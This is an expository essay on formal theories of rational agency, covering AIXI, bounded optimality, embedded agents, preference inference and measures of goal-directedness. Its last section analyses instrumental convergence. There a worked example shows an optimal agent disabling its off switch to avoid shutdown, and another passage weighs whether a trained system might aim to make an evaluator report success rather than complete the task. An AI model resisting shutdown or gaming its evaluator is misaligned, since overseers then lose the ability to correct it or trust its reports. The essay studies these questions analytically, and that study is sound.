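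The first two answers can also coincide. If the predictor predicts by running a copy of the agent, an agent that might be the copy can influence what goes into the box, so it has an ordinary causal reason to leave the \$1,000.

Wyeth considers AIXI "arguably" the general solution to the question about actions, but thinks nobody has one for policies or designs. He doubts that the question about designs has an answer as general as AIXI, because the best thing to build depends on the universe it is built in. If a flood is coming, for example, the best thing to build may be a boat, which isn't intelligent.

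In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?*, Wyeth applies the point to a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. In the proposal's most extreme form, an agent is some of the bits on a Turing machine's tape, and the problem is how to set those bits to maximise expected reward. Wyeth sees no reason why the best setting should be the same for different universal machines, and he expects the best agent in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, to look totally different. He makes the same objection to Russell's framework, since the best program for one computer may not run on another with a different operating system.

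This objection counts against universality more than objectivity. Once somebody has defined reward, human opinion doesn't determine which arrangement of matter earns the most reward in a given world. But if the answer changes from one world to the next, there is no design that every reasoner should want to build or become. Wyeth expects that treating the agent as separate from its environment will usually be accurate enough in universes like ours, and recommends starting with that assumption and correcting for the errors. This seems like sensible engineering advice, but accepting it means giving up the claim that AIXI's standard holds everywhere.

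### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), which Hutter co-authored, tries to remove part of the boundary. AIXI has beliefs about environments and treats its own actions as free inputs. The new agents have beliefs about universes, each describing an agent together with its surroundings, so they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. An agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about what others will do.

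Return to the twin prisoner's dilemma, and suppose the agent believes that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability $s$. It expects $3s$ from cooperating and $s + 5(1-s)$ from defecting, so it cooperates when

$$3s > 5-4s, \quad\text{that is, when } s > 5/7 \approx 0.71 .$$

An exact copy has $s = 1$, so two copies that reason this way both cooperate. They are following evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good an outcome the agent should expect given that it takes them. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, so an agent that follows it defects against a copy.

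The belief in similarity can follow from a universal prior, without an extra assumption. Such a prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and a program for a universe with two similar agents is shorter than one for two unrelated agents because it can reuse most of one agent's description for the other. The paper proves that a universal prior always implies some statistical connection between the agent's policy and its surroundings.

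The agents' predictions converge on the truth only if their list of universes includes the real one, even though that universe contains other agents reasoning about them. The paper ensures this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. It avoids contradiction by answering at random where necessary, such as when a program uses the device to predict its own action and then does the opposite.

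The theory replaces AIXI's single best policy with two kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself and its resemblance to the other agents. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is a best response given how similar the agents actually are. This second kind is the theory's counterpart to the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The paper proves that the agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the true universe is on their lists.

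A subjective equilibrium is a weak kind of optimality. Two agents that each believe their choices are unconnected will both defect, and neither expects to do better by choosing differently, although both would gain from cooperating. Like AIXI, they can predict what happens accurately and still have wrong beliefs about actions nobody takes. They still need a universal prior, and no computer can run the reflective oracle, so the theory deals with the agent's boundary but not its limited computation.

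Researchers disagree about how much the change matters in practice. Wyeth suspects that theories that account for such non-causal connections outperform causal decision theory only on a very narrow range of problems, unless the agents are simple programs that someone can copy exactly. The connection probably fades quickly in large, complicated systems that merely resemble each other. In the example above, the connection stops making a difference once $s$ falls to 5/7.

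### Bennett's charge of computational dualism

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, raises a broader objection. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he calls claims about AIXI's behaviour highly subjective and attributes this to the assumption that thinking takes place in isolation from the environment. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he names the problem computational dualism, with software and hardware in the places of mind and matter. A program does nothing until hardware interprets it, so in his view nobody can say how well software will perform without specifying what runs it.

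Suppose an engineer swaps the two wires that connect a computer to a slot machine's buttons. A program that was perfect for Lefty now presses right and earns nothing, although its code is unchanged. Bennett concludes that the idea of intelligent software is flawed. He proposes describing every part of the world, including the agent, as relations between basic states of the environment, so that no separate interpreter remains.

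Bennett's charge is right about programs, but bounded optimality already allows for it, because the value $V(l,M,E)$ depends on the machine $M$. The charge is less clearly right about AIXI, which is a policy rather than a program. For AIXI, a machine with crossed wires is another computable environment, and with an ordinary prior AIXI would discover the crossed wires after a press or two. AIXI can't avoid depending on one interpreter, the reference machine, and Bennett's charge is strongest there.

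In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) argues that a reasoner should choose the weakest hypothesis that fits the data, meaning the one that rules out as little else as possible, rather than the simplest. He works with a finite language and measures a hypothesis's weakness by how many statements are compatible with it, regardless of its length.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the data leave ten statements open, and every subset of them is equally likely to be the set of correct ones. A hypothesis that allows three of the statements covers $2^3 = 8$ of the 1,024 subsets, while one that allows five covers $2^5 = 32$. The weaker hypothesis, which allows five, is therefore four times as likely to cover the correct subset. Bennett proves that choosing the weakest valid hypothesis is necessary and sufficient to maximise the probability of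 generalising correctly, and that choosing the shortest is neither necessary nor sufficient.

He tested the idea on binary arithmetic. Each task had 16 cases, one for every four-bit input, and each case was a string of four input bits and four output bits. The program was given 6, 10 or 14 of the cases and formed both the weakest and the shortest hypothesis in propositional logic that fitted them. It then used each hypothesis to fill in a missing bit in all 16 cases. A trial succeeded only if every case was right. The table gives the share of successful trials.

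| Cases seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The weakest hypothesis succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. The 1.1 comes from a difference of one percentage point, which means little with at most a few hundred trials, but the gaps with 14 cases are large.

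This is reasonable evidence that choosing the weakest hypothesis works better than choosing the shortest in one small logical language. We can infer much less from it about AIXI, because Solomonoff's method averages over all hypotheses instead of choosing the shortest. The hypotheses' lengths also depended on propositional logic, in which the rules of arithmetic are awkward to state. In a language with addition built in, the shortest hypothesis might have been the right one after a few cases.

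The theorem's assumption that all tasks are equally likely is itself a prior. If some regularities are more common than others, a reasoner who knew this could do better by favouring the more common ones.

Weakness also depends on the language used to count statements. Suppose one forecast allows rain and another allows snow or sunshine. In a language with only those three words for weather, the second forecast is weaker, because it allows two statements and the first allows one. In a language that replaces "rain" with "drizzle", "shower" and "downpour", the first forecast allows three statements and becomes the weaker one. Brevity depends on the language too, so using weakness instead doesn't avoid having to choose one.

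Bennett can answer that an agent doesn't choose its language, because its body determines which distinctions it can make. *How to Build Conscious Machines* (Bennett, 2025) goes further by treating hardware as another layer that physics interprets, much as hardware interprets software. He argues that simple hypotheses generalise well in practice because they also tend to be weak. If he is right about bodies, the preferred hypothesis depends on the agent, and a human and an octopus should sometimes prefer different ones. An objective ranking for all agents would need a list of basic states fixed by the world itself, which nobody has.

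### Is there a clean theory of limited agents?

Researchers on the foundations of agency often say that "we are confused about agency". In February 2026, Wyeth used the phrase as the title of a post that disputes it. He gave a probability of about 65% that it wrongly describes what people know. He compares agency to biological life, which has common principles, such as evolution, a common genetic material and thermodynamic limits, but also many different mechanisms. In the later discussion, he wrote that maximising expected utility works quite well as a theory of ideal agents, and that he doesn't expect an elegant theory of limited agents.

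One critic replied that expected utility theory has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better theory remains to be found, and compared the situation to physics before Einstein. Wyeth answered that Einstein replaced one elegant theory with another, which seldom happens outside physics, and that he sees no reason to expect it here. Another participant argued that a complete theory of limited agents should become the theory of unlimited agents as the limits disappear. That is a sensible test for a proposed theory, but as Wyeth pointed out, it doesn't show that such a theory exists.

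A third reply used his comparison with biology to argue against him. A biologist who had just learned Linnaeus's classification of species might have thought the main concepts were in place, even though Darwin and genetics were still to come. The critic accepted that a theory of limited agents can't remove all the detail, but said this doesn't rule out deep understanding. A laptop's operating system is complicated, since it must handle a keyboard, a screen and a wireless connection, but people can understand it because its designers followed general principles.

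One commenter claimed that the boundary between an agent and its surroundings exists only in our descriptions. Another objected that far more information flows within each person's brain than between the people exchanging comments, and that any sufficiently detailed description would have to include this difference. The objection is convincing in that physical facts make some boundaries much better than others, but they don't settle every case, such as whether two copies of a program are one agent.

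Bounded optimality makes the disagreement more precise. Its definition fits on one line and applies to any machine, but the solutions may have no short description. Russell and Subramanian expected the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane", and they agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure for a limited reasoner may be neither elegant nor illuminating. Their mail sorter has a tidy solution only because they treat its procedures as black boxes with known speeds and qualities. The best chess program for a small computer might be a mass of special cases that works for reasons no one could summarise.

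If most solutions are like that, limited agents on different machines may have little in common beyond the definition they satisfy. Wyeth's critics hope that good solutions share a structure that doesn't depend on the machine. Neither side offered a proof. Wyeth's pessimism rests partly on intuitions from theoretical computer science, and his critics' optimism on the history of other sciences.

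## When a system counts as a rational agent

The theories described so far start with an agent whose goal, actions and percepts are already labelled, and ask which policy or program is best for it. People who model an animal, a company or a computer as a rational agent instead start with its behaviour and look for a goal that the behaviour serves. Calling a system a rational agent is informative only if some systems don't qualify, and on the loosest reading of the term every system qualifies.

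### Every behaviour maximises some reward

Suppose a tap drips once a second. If we say that it earns a reward of 1 for every second in which it drips exactly once, and 0 otherwise, the tap is a perfect reward-maximiser. The same recipe works for any deterministic policy $\pi$. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, wrote the reward as

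$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \pi(s)=a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the situation and $a$ the action. For a system that acts at random, a reward of 0 for everything will do, because every policy is then optimal. So every policy is optimal for some reward, much as every deterministic policy with a finite lifetime is an AIXI for some universal prior.

We can't use a reward of this kind to predict what a system will do, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the system does in every situation. If we watch the tap for an hour, we can write down its reward for that hour, but we can't use that reward to predict what the tap will do when the water pressure drops. By contrast, somebody who knows that a chess player wants to win can often predict the player's reply to a position neither has seen before.

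### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. He called this method of prediction the intentional stance. It involves working out what a rational agent would do, given the system's beliefs and desires. Another method, which he called the physical stance, is to apply the laws of physics to what the system is made of.

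*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description, while a mechanical description of its policy network would consist mostly of a long list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

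This seems to make agency depend on the observer. A being that could track every particle in a Go-playing computer would predict its moves perfectly without mentioning Go. Dennett replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) that data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing them in full, whether or not anybody has found the shorter description. One of his examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which one could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of cells on a grid. An observer could predict everything that happens by updating the cells one by one, but treating the computer as a chess player trying to win predicts the next move with much less work, and this shortcut works only because the regularity is really there.

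The reply convincingly answers the charge that observers simply invent agency. Observers may still disagree, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and a shorter description may also be less accurate. Dennett accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no deeper fact to settle which was right.

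### A dieter who eats cake

An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that the system is rational, but people often act against their own aims. To describe people, the observer has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong, and their behaviour shows only the combined result.

Suppose a dieter doesn't buy cake when shopping but eats it when somebody serves it at a party. At least three explanations fit this behaviour.

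| Account | What the dieter cares about | How the dieter chooses | In the shop | At the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Eating party cake (+1), leaving shop cake (+1) | Takes the highest value | Leaves it (1 against 0) | Eats it (1 against 0) |
| Biased health-seeker | Pleasure from cake (+2), later harm to health (−5) | Takes the highest value, but counts only a quarter of anything that comes later | Leaves it (0 against −0.75) | Eats it (0.75 against 0) |
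| Anti-rational cake-hater | Eating party cake (−1), leaving shop cake (−1) | Takes the lowest value | Leaves it (−1 against 0) | Eats it (−1 against 0) |

For the health-seeker, both the pleasure and the harm are still to come when the dieter is in the shop, so buying the cake is worth $(2-5)/4 = -0.75$. At the party, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, so eating the cake is worth $2-5/4 = 0.75$.

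Even if the dieter says afterwards, "I wish I hadn't eaten that," the health-seeker account is not the only one that fits, because speaking is another action. The cake-lover may also enjoy complaining, and the cake-hater, who always does the worst thing available, may hate complaining.

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that the problem is general. They use the term "planner" for the dieter's way of choosing, which is a function $p$ that turns a reward $R$ into a policy. A pair $(p,R)$ fits the policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Every possible reward is part of some fitting pair, because one planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. A dieter with that planner wants nothing and just has fixed habits.

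More observation doesn't help, because the observer in the proof already knows what the dieter would do in every situation. If the observer knew that the dieter always chose optimally, watching the dieter in enough different environments would reveal the reward, except for its zero point and scale. This method fails if the dieter may be irrational in some unknown way.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because a friend should offer cake to the cake-lover and keep it away from the health-seeker. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that when every reward is possible, any policy the helper follows will, under some reward, have at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

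### Why simplicity does not settle it

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that Occam's razor does not favour the health-seeker, even though the cake-lover's desires look contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program for the planner and the reward together.

Suppose the shortest planner-reward pair that fits the dieter's whole policy is 1,000 bits long. A program can run that planner on that reward to get the policy. A few more instructions, say 50 bits, turn the policy into $R_\pi$ and add a planner that takes the highest reward. The cake-lover account therefore needs at most 1,050 bits. The same argument applies to the cake-hater account and the account in which the dieter wants nothing, so all three are close to the shortest possible length.

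A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to include the size of every human bias. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account would have to include the size of the mistake in each price.

This part of the argument is a conjecture, but an important one. A difference of 50 bits is a factor of about $10^{15}$ in a universal prior, so if the sensible account were the shortest, the razor could still favour it heavily. The conjecture seems plausible because a program can reproduce the dieter's behaviour without marking which parts are desires and which are errors, and those marks take extra bits.

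Reversing the signs adds even less complexity. Any account can become its opposite if we replace $R$ with $-R$ and make the planner treat every reward as its negative, which takes only a few instructions. The health-seeker then becomes somebody who wants to be ill but acts against that goal. Mindermann and Armstrong concede that all of this assumes a reasonable description language, since some language can describe the sensible account in one bit, but nobody has found a neutral way to define "reasonable".

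The cake-hater is arguably not a real rival to the cake-lover. If wanting something means tending to bring it about, a person who reliably brings about what they "hate" actually wants it, and the two accounts differ only in sign. This seems right, but it doesn't help us choose between the cake-lover and the health-seeker, because those accounts differ in more than sign.

### Assumptions about people

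Separating desires from mistakes requires a further assumption. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, the dieter doesn't hate cake. If regret usually follows a mistake, or if people's calm statements about their goals are more reliable than what they do at parties, the dieter probably wants to be healthy. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and they argue that we cannot derive them from observation alone.

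People often agree about what someone wants and whether that person has made a mistake. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. But they also cite two studies that show limits to this agreement. In one, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In the other, people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem that tests the independence axiom, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

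Evolution could help explain the dieter's craving without relying on human opinion, but it wouldn't show whether the dieter wants to give in to it. We could ask which goal the dieter's habits would have served in the environment where they evolved, given the limits of a human brain. Eating any sugar within reach was probably sensible when sugar was scarce. Inferring the dieter's goals this way assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption Mindermann and Armstrong reject.

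An alien observer might accept that living things do better than chance, since an animal that fled from food and approached predators would soon die. The alien would have less reason to trust what humans say over what they eat, so to that extent the usual interpretation of the dieter depends on a human standard.

### Agents and devices

Several researchers have tried to state when a goal-based description is more than a relabelling. Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's stances into a comparison of probabilities. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent is a goal together with a policy that mostly pursues it. The observer starts with a probability of one half for each kind of description. If $M_g(h)$ is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour $h$, and $M_d(h)$ is the average for the device descriptions, then

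$$P(\text{agent}\mid h)=\frac{M_g(h)}{M_g(h)+M_d(h)} .$$

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and sometimes takes a wrong step. A device reacts only to its last move and what is in front of it. The odds below follow from the likelihoods they report.

| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
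|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path is stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple set of reactions would have led there. The agent and device descriptions both fit the random path badly, and it counts as a device only because the device descriptions fit slightly better.

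The verdict depends on which descriptions the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The odds were about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent when the observer allowed agents to change their goals, but about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device when goals had to stay fixed.

A universal prior over devices doesn't remove this dependence. Every computable agent is also a program, so the list of devices includes it, but its description as a device is longer because it must include the instructions that turn a goal into actions. If those instructions took 20 bits, the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed about a million to 1, however long the observer watched. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computation time. Agents' planning time would not be penalised, though, so almost everything might then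 look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for complicated goals.

They call the result subjective because it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. An octopus or an alien could make the same comparison with its own list of descriptions, so the verdict depends on the observer, who need not be human.

### Changing the consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would do nothing different in a wider pipe. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

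In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of ice, it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right finds the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$, and going left finds it with probability 0.30. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The mouse passes the test if it starts going left.

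The method can also distinguish ends from means. Suppose the experimenter ensures that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

Whether a thermostat counts as a rational agent depends on what we include in the system. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before and fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most programs trained by rewards. The finished program usually can't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different program if the conditions had been different.

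The test gives evidence about the dieter too. If somebody invented a harmless cake and the dieter began buying it, health must have influenced the earlier choices. But the proof that the method identifies goals correctly assumes that agents always choose optimally. Without that assumption, the test leaves open whether the dieter was seeking health badly or avoiding it badly.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

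*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) identifies another weakness in the causal test. The test requires someone to separate ordinary events, such as where a mouse lands, from the mechanisms behind them, such as how slippery the ice is. The paper shows that the test can find an agent in one diagram of the mouse and none in another, although both diagrams describe essentially the same situation.

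Their alternative gives a score instead of a yes or no. For a goal $U$ and each level of success that is achievable, they take the most random policy that reaches that level. These policies form a set $\Pi_U$, which represents pursuit of the goal at every degree of competence. The score measures how much better the best of them predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbf{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right].$$

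Here $D$ runs over the decisions, $\pi'(D)$ is the probability that $\pi'$ gives to the decision actually made, and $n_D$ is the number of options.

Take a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, so the score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5\approx 0.19 .$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that decides by tossing a coin scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, so the score doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because failing so consistently is unlikely to be an accident, and they note that a minus sign could mark such failure.

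The measure avoids the trivial reward only if the observer defines goals over something other than the system's own actions, because with a rich enough set of goals over actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. If the observer leaves out what the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the measure as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

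The score also depends on the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different situations and get very different scores. Unlike the causal test, the measure can't always separate ends from means. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week.

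In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to two. The best policy's score, measured against the true goal, fell from 37.8 to 21.4. More policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at the goal.

Vanessa Kosoy builds a measure directly on this idea. It asks how likely a randomly chosen policy is to do at least as well as the system, where short programs are more likely choices. If the chance is one in 1,024, the system scores 10 bits for that goal. The measure then subtracts the length of the goal's own description and takes the best result over all goals:

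$$\max_U\Bigl[-\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\bigl(V_U^{\pi'}\ge V_U^{\pi}\bigr)-K(U)\Bigr].$$

The tap scores almost nothing on this measure for the goal "drip exactly as this tap drips". Few random policies would earn the full reward for that goal, but describing the reward takes about as many bits as describing the tap's behaviour, so the two terms roughly cancel.

Something similar happens to an ideal optimiser, which would score low even though it pursues its goal relentlessly. A program that searches through every plan for the best one can be very short, apart from its description of the goal, so random choice would produce it fairly often. When a critic pointed this out, Kosoy agreed and called the simple version a toy model. A realistic version would count computation time as well as length, so a short program with an enormous running time would no longer count as simple.

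Kosoy also withdrew an initial conjecture that the measure would identify a unique goal. Two goals can differ only in situations that the system never enters and still have the same best policy. The result also depends on the reference machine that determines which policies and goals are simple, and on the environments in which the policies are compared.

### Is the individual agent a cultural idea?

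With all these methods, researchers look for agency in a single system with a boundary and a goal. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle challenge that starting point with evidence from sociology and anthropology. They argue that agency is a status people give one another in social life, and that it makes no sense apart from accountability, meaning who may be praised or blamed and who owes an explanation.

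Timaite and Castelle draw part of their evidence from language. Some languages mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". In Samoan, such markers can show whom a speaker considers responsible for an event. They also follow earlier scholars in tracing the idea of autonomy to Enlightenment traditions of individual liberty and moral judgement.

They then examined six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research. All six included control over one's behaviour, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability. His was also the only one that did not treat agency purely as a property of an individual.

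A defender of the formal tests can reply that a concept's origin doesn't settle whether it is accurate. Engineers developed thermodynamics partly to improve steam engines, yet it also applies to stars. A mouse that changes direction whenever the cheese moves does so whatever language the observer speaks. Attributions of agency can also be wrong. For example, someone who thinks a storm is angry with a village will wrongly expect it to follow the villagers when they leave.

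The reply works for claims about prediction. It also shows that it is hard to tie all agency to accountability, since an octopus that hunts alone is accountable to nobody but still adjusts its route when the crab moves. Timaite and Castelle's argument about boundaries is stronger. The result of the causal test depends on whether we count the thermostat alone or together with its designers, and if we habitually look for one goal inside one body, we may miss the better description.

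Their account also addresses responsibility, which the formal tests do not settle. When a self-driving car crashes, an engineer may be able to show that the car's software adapts to its surroundings and that the passenger was asleep. People still have to make the rules that determine whether the passenger, the manufacturer or somebody else should be held responsible.

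## Whether capable systems behave like rational agents

The rational-agent model has at least three uses. An engineer uses it as a standard when comparing a delivery robot's route with the shortest possible one. An economist uses it to predict that drivers will buy less petrol when the price rises. A detective uses it to infer a suspect's goal by asking what the suspect stood to gain.

The rational-agent model can be used to judge a system's behaviour, to predict it, or to infer the system's goals, and each use needs different support. The model can be a useful standard even if no real system ever meets it, but its predictions are wrong if the system behaves differently. Even when the predictions succeed, the inferred goal can be wrong, because a different goal combined with different mistakes may produce the same behaviour.

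Arguments about advanced AI often turn the yardstick into a prediction:

1. An optimal agent would do X.
2. As systems become more capable, they come closer to optimal.
3. Therefore sufficiently capable systems will do X.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a report on how AI might develop beyond human level. Its fourteen authors include Hutter, Legg, Orseau, Bales and Wyeth. The report describes "instrumental convergence", an idea from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. According to this idea, agents with very different final goals will tend to seek resources, save time and keep themselves running, because these things help with almost any goal. A common example, which the report discusses, is resisting shutdown.

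### What an optimal agent would do

What an optimal agent does depends on its prior, its goal and how it discounts future rewards. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy that yields some reward, including one that never touches the off switch.

The discount can matter just as much. Suppose an agent earns 1 per cycle and knows that somebody will switch it off in 30 cycles. It can disable the switch only now, and would lose the current cycle's reward by doing so. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the rewards from cycle 30 onwards are worth $0.95^{30}/0.05 \approx 4.3$ today, so an optimal agent disables the switch. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they are worth about 0.42, so an optimal agent with the same kind of reward leaves the switch alone.

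An agent's behaviour also depends on the kind of goal it has. An agent that maximises reward may enter a "delusion box", a device that alters the agent's sensory inputs to show the highest reward. Genewein and colleagues contrast this with an agent that seeks knowledge, which would lose interest in the box once it had learned how the box worked. They expect such an agent to avoid irreversible changes, and to cooperate more readily because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. They also cite designs that would, in theory, make an agent accept correction or remain indifferent to interruption.

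So "optimal agents resist shutdown" is shorthand for a claim about agents with long horizons, ordinary priors and goals that shutdown would frustrate. These may well be most of the agents people worry about, but showing that a future system will be one of them requires more evidence than its capability.

### Closer in score or closer in behaviour

If "capable" means having a high Legg-Hutter score, more capable systems are closer to optimal by definition. Genewein and colleagues describe a continuum of intelligence that passes through human-level AI, which roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, then superintelligence, which outperforms large organisations of experts, and ends at AIXI.

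However, a system can score almost as high as AIXI while behaving differently from it in some environments. Suppose the environments in which someone threatens to switch the agent off have 2% of the total weight. An agent that copied AIXI exactly until such a threat appeared, and then did nothing about it, would score at most 0.02 less than AIXI. A system whose score rose from 0.5 below the maximum to 0.03 below it would have become far more capable, but its score would give no reason to expect it to resist shutdown.

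If every policy without a behaviour X scores at least $c$ below the maximum, any system that scores less than $c$ below the maximum must do X. Learning from experience has a large $c$, because an agent that ignores its percepts does badly almost everywhere. We can therefore predict with confidence that very capable agents will learn. A habit that matters only in rare situations has a small $c$, so we can predict it only in systems extremely close to the maximum.

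Physical systems may never get that close to optimal behaviour, since no computer can run AIXI. The best program for a limited machine can work quite differently from an ideal agent. Genewein and colleagues expect that even a superintelligence will have to rely on shortcuts in chess, though it may still play extremely well. Even if we know the upper limit on its performance, we can predict little about which shortcuts it will use or where they will fail.

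They also say that agents with similar scores below the maximum can have very different abilities, for example because they specialise in different tasks. A more specialised method, such as a large neural network, may even do better than AIXI on a particular benchmark. As the set of tasks grows, AIXI eventually does better, provided it has had the same training data.

### How far trained systems resemble AIXI

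The way engineers build AI systems would better support the prediction that capable systems behave like rational agents. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text through training that penalizes it for giving the actual text a low probability. Good prediction and good compression are equivalent, so Genewein and colleagues describe this training as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Adding a planning method to the predictor would complete AIXI's recipe. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far current agents do this kind of planning, and they acknowledge a significant gap between AIXI theory and practice.

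In March 2026 Wyeth made a similar case in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. He considers the picture of a planner with a black-box predictor "pretty accurate" for current AI, because researchers can read a pretrained network's probabilities but understand little of what happens inside it. He says the picture fails when developers train the network further with rewards, as they usually do, because this produces habits of behaviour without any visible plan or goal. Someone who thinks of the result as a small AIXI may overestimate how much of its reasoning they can inspect.

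Training a system with reward also needn't make it pursue reward. AIXI pursues reward by definition. Reward shaped a trained system's behaviour, and the researcher Alex Turner has argued that it is therefore not the system's target. The system might have learned to pursue something else that coincided with reward during training.

In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one commenter replies that developers have rewarded these systems on a very wide range of tasks, and that systems which generalise well should eventually generalise somewhat like AIXI. The commenter asks why a new year would make a system abandon reward for some other goal but not make it forget how to program. The commenter is unsure, however, and grants that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the long run, if at all.

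The comparison works against bizarre goals that switch on a certain date, but less well against ordinary ones. "Complete the task" and "make the evaluator report that the task is complete" are both simple, and they lead to the same actions as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes. A preference for simple rules doesn't favour one over the other, so a system that generalises sensibly could end up with either goal.

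### People as a test case

People are very capable compared with other animals, so they offer a test of whether capability brings behaviour close to the rational-agent model. Psychologists have found that people depart from the model in predictable ways. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everybody, 72% chose the certain option. Another group had to choose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. These are the same two options, but only 22% chose the certain one. A ranking based only on the outcomes cannot produce both results.

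Many economists and computer scientists deal with mistakes by adding noise. In the usual noisy-rational model, a person with options $a, b, \dots$ picks $a$ with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u(b)}},$$

where $u$ is the person's utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose the better option. With utilities of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 2$, they pick the better option about 88% of the time.

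The model allows for occasional slips but not consistent ones. If the utilities depend only on who lives and who dies, it predicts the same percentages for both descriptions of the disease. It can also give odd answers when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take the red bus, and the company then adds a blue bus on the same route. The model gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the predicted probability of driving falls from one half to one third even though the buses differ only in colour.

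These failures matter when we use the model to infer goals. If the dieter eats cake at most parties, an observer who assumes that slips are random will mistake this predictable weakness for a desire and conclude that the dieter cares more about cake than about health.

In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths try to explain such errors as the result of using a limited brain well. The approach is close to bounded optimality. The researcher states the problem the mind has to solve, the mental operations it can use, and the time and effort they take, then works out the best strategy and compares it with what people do.

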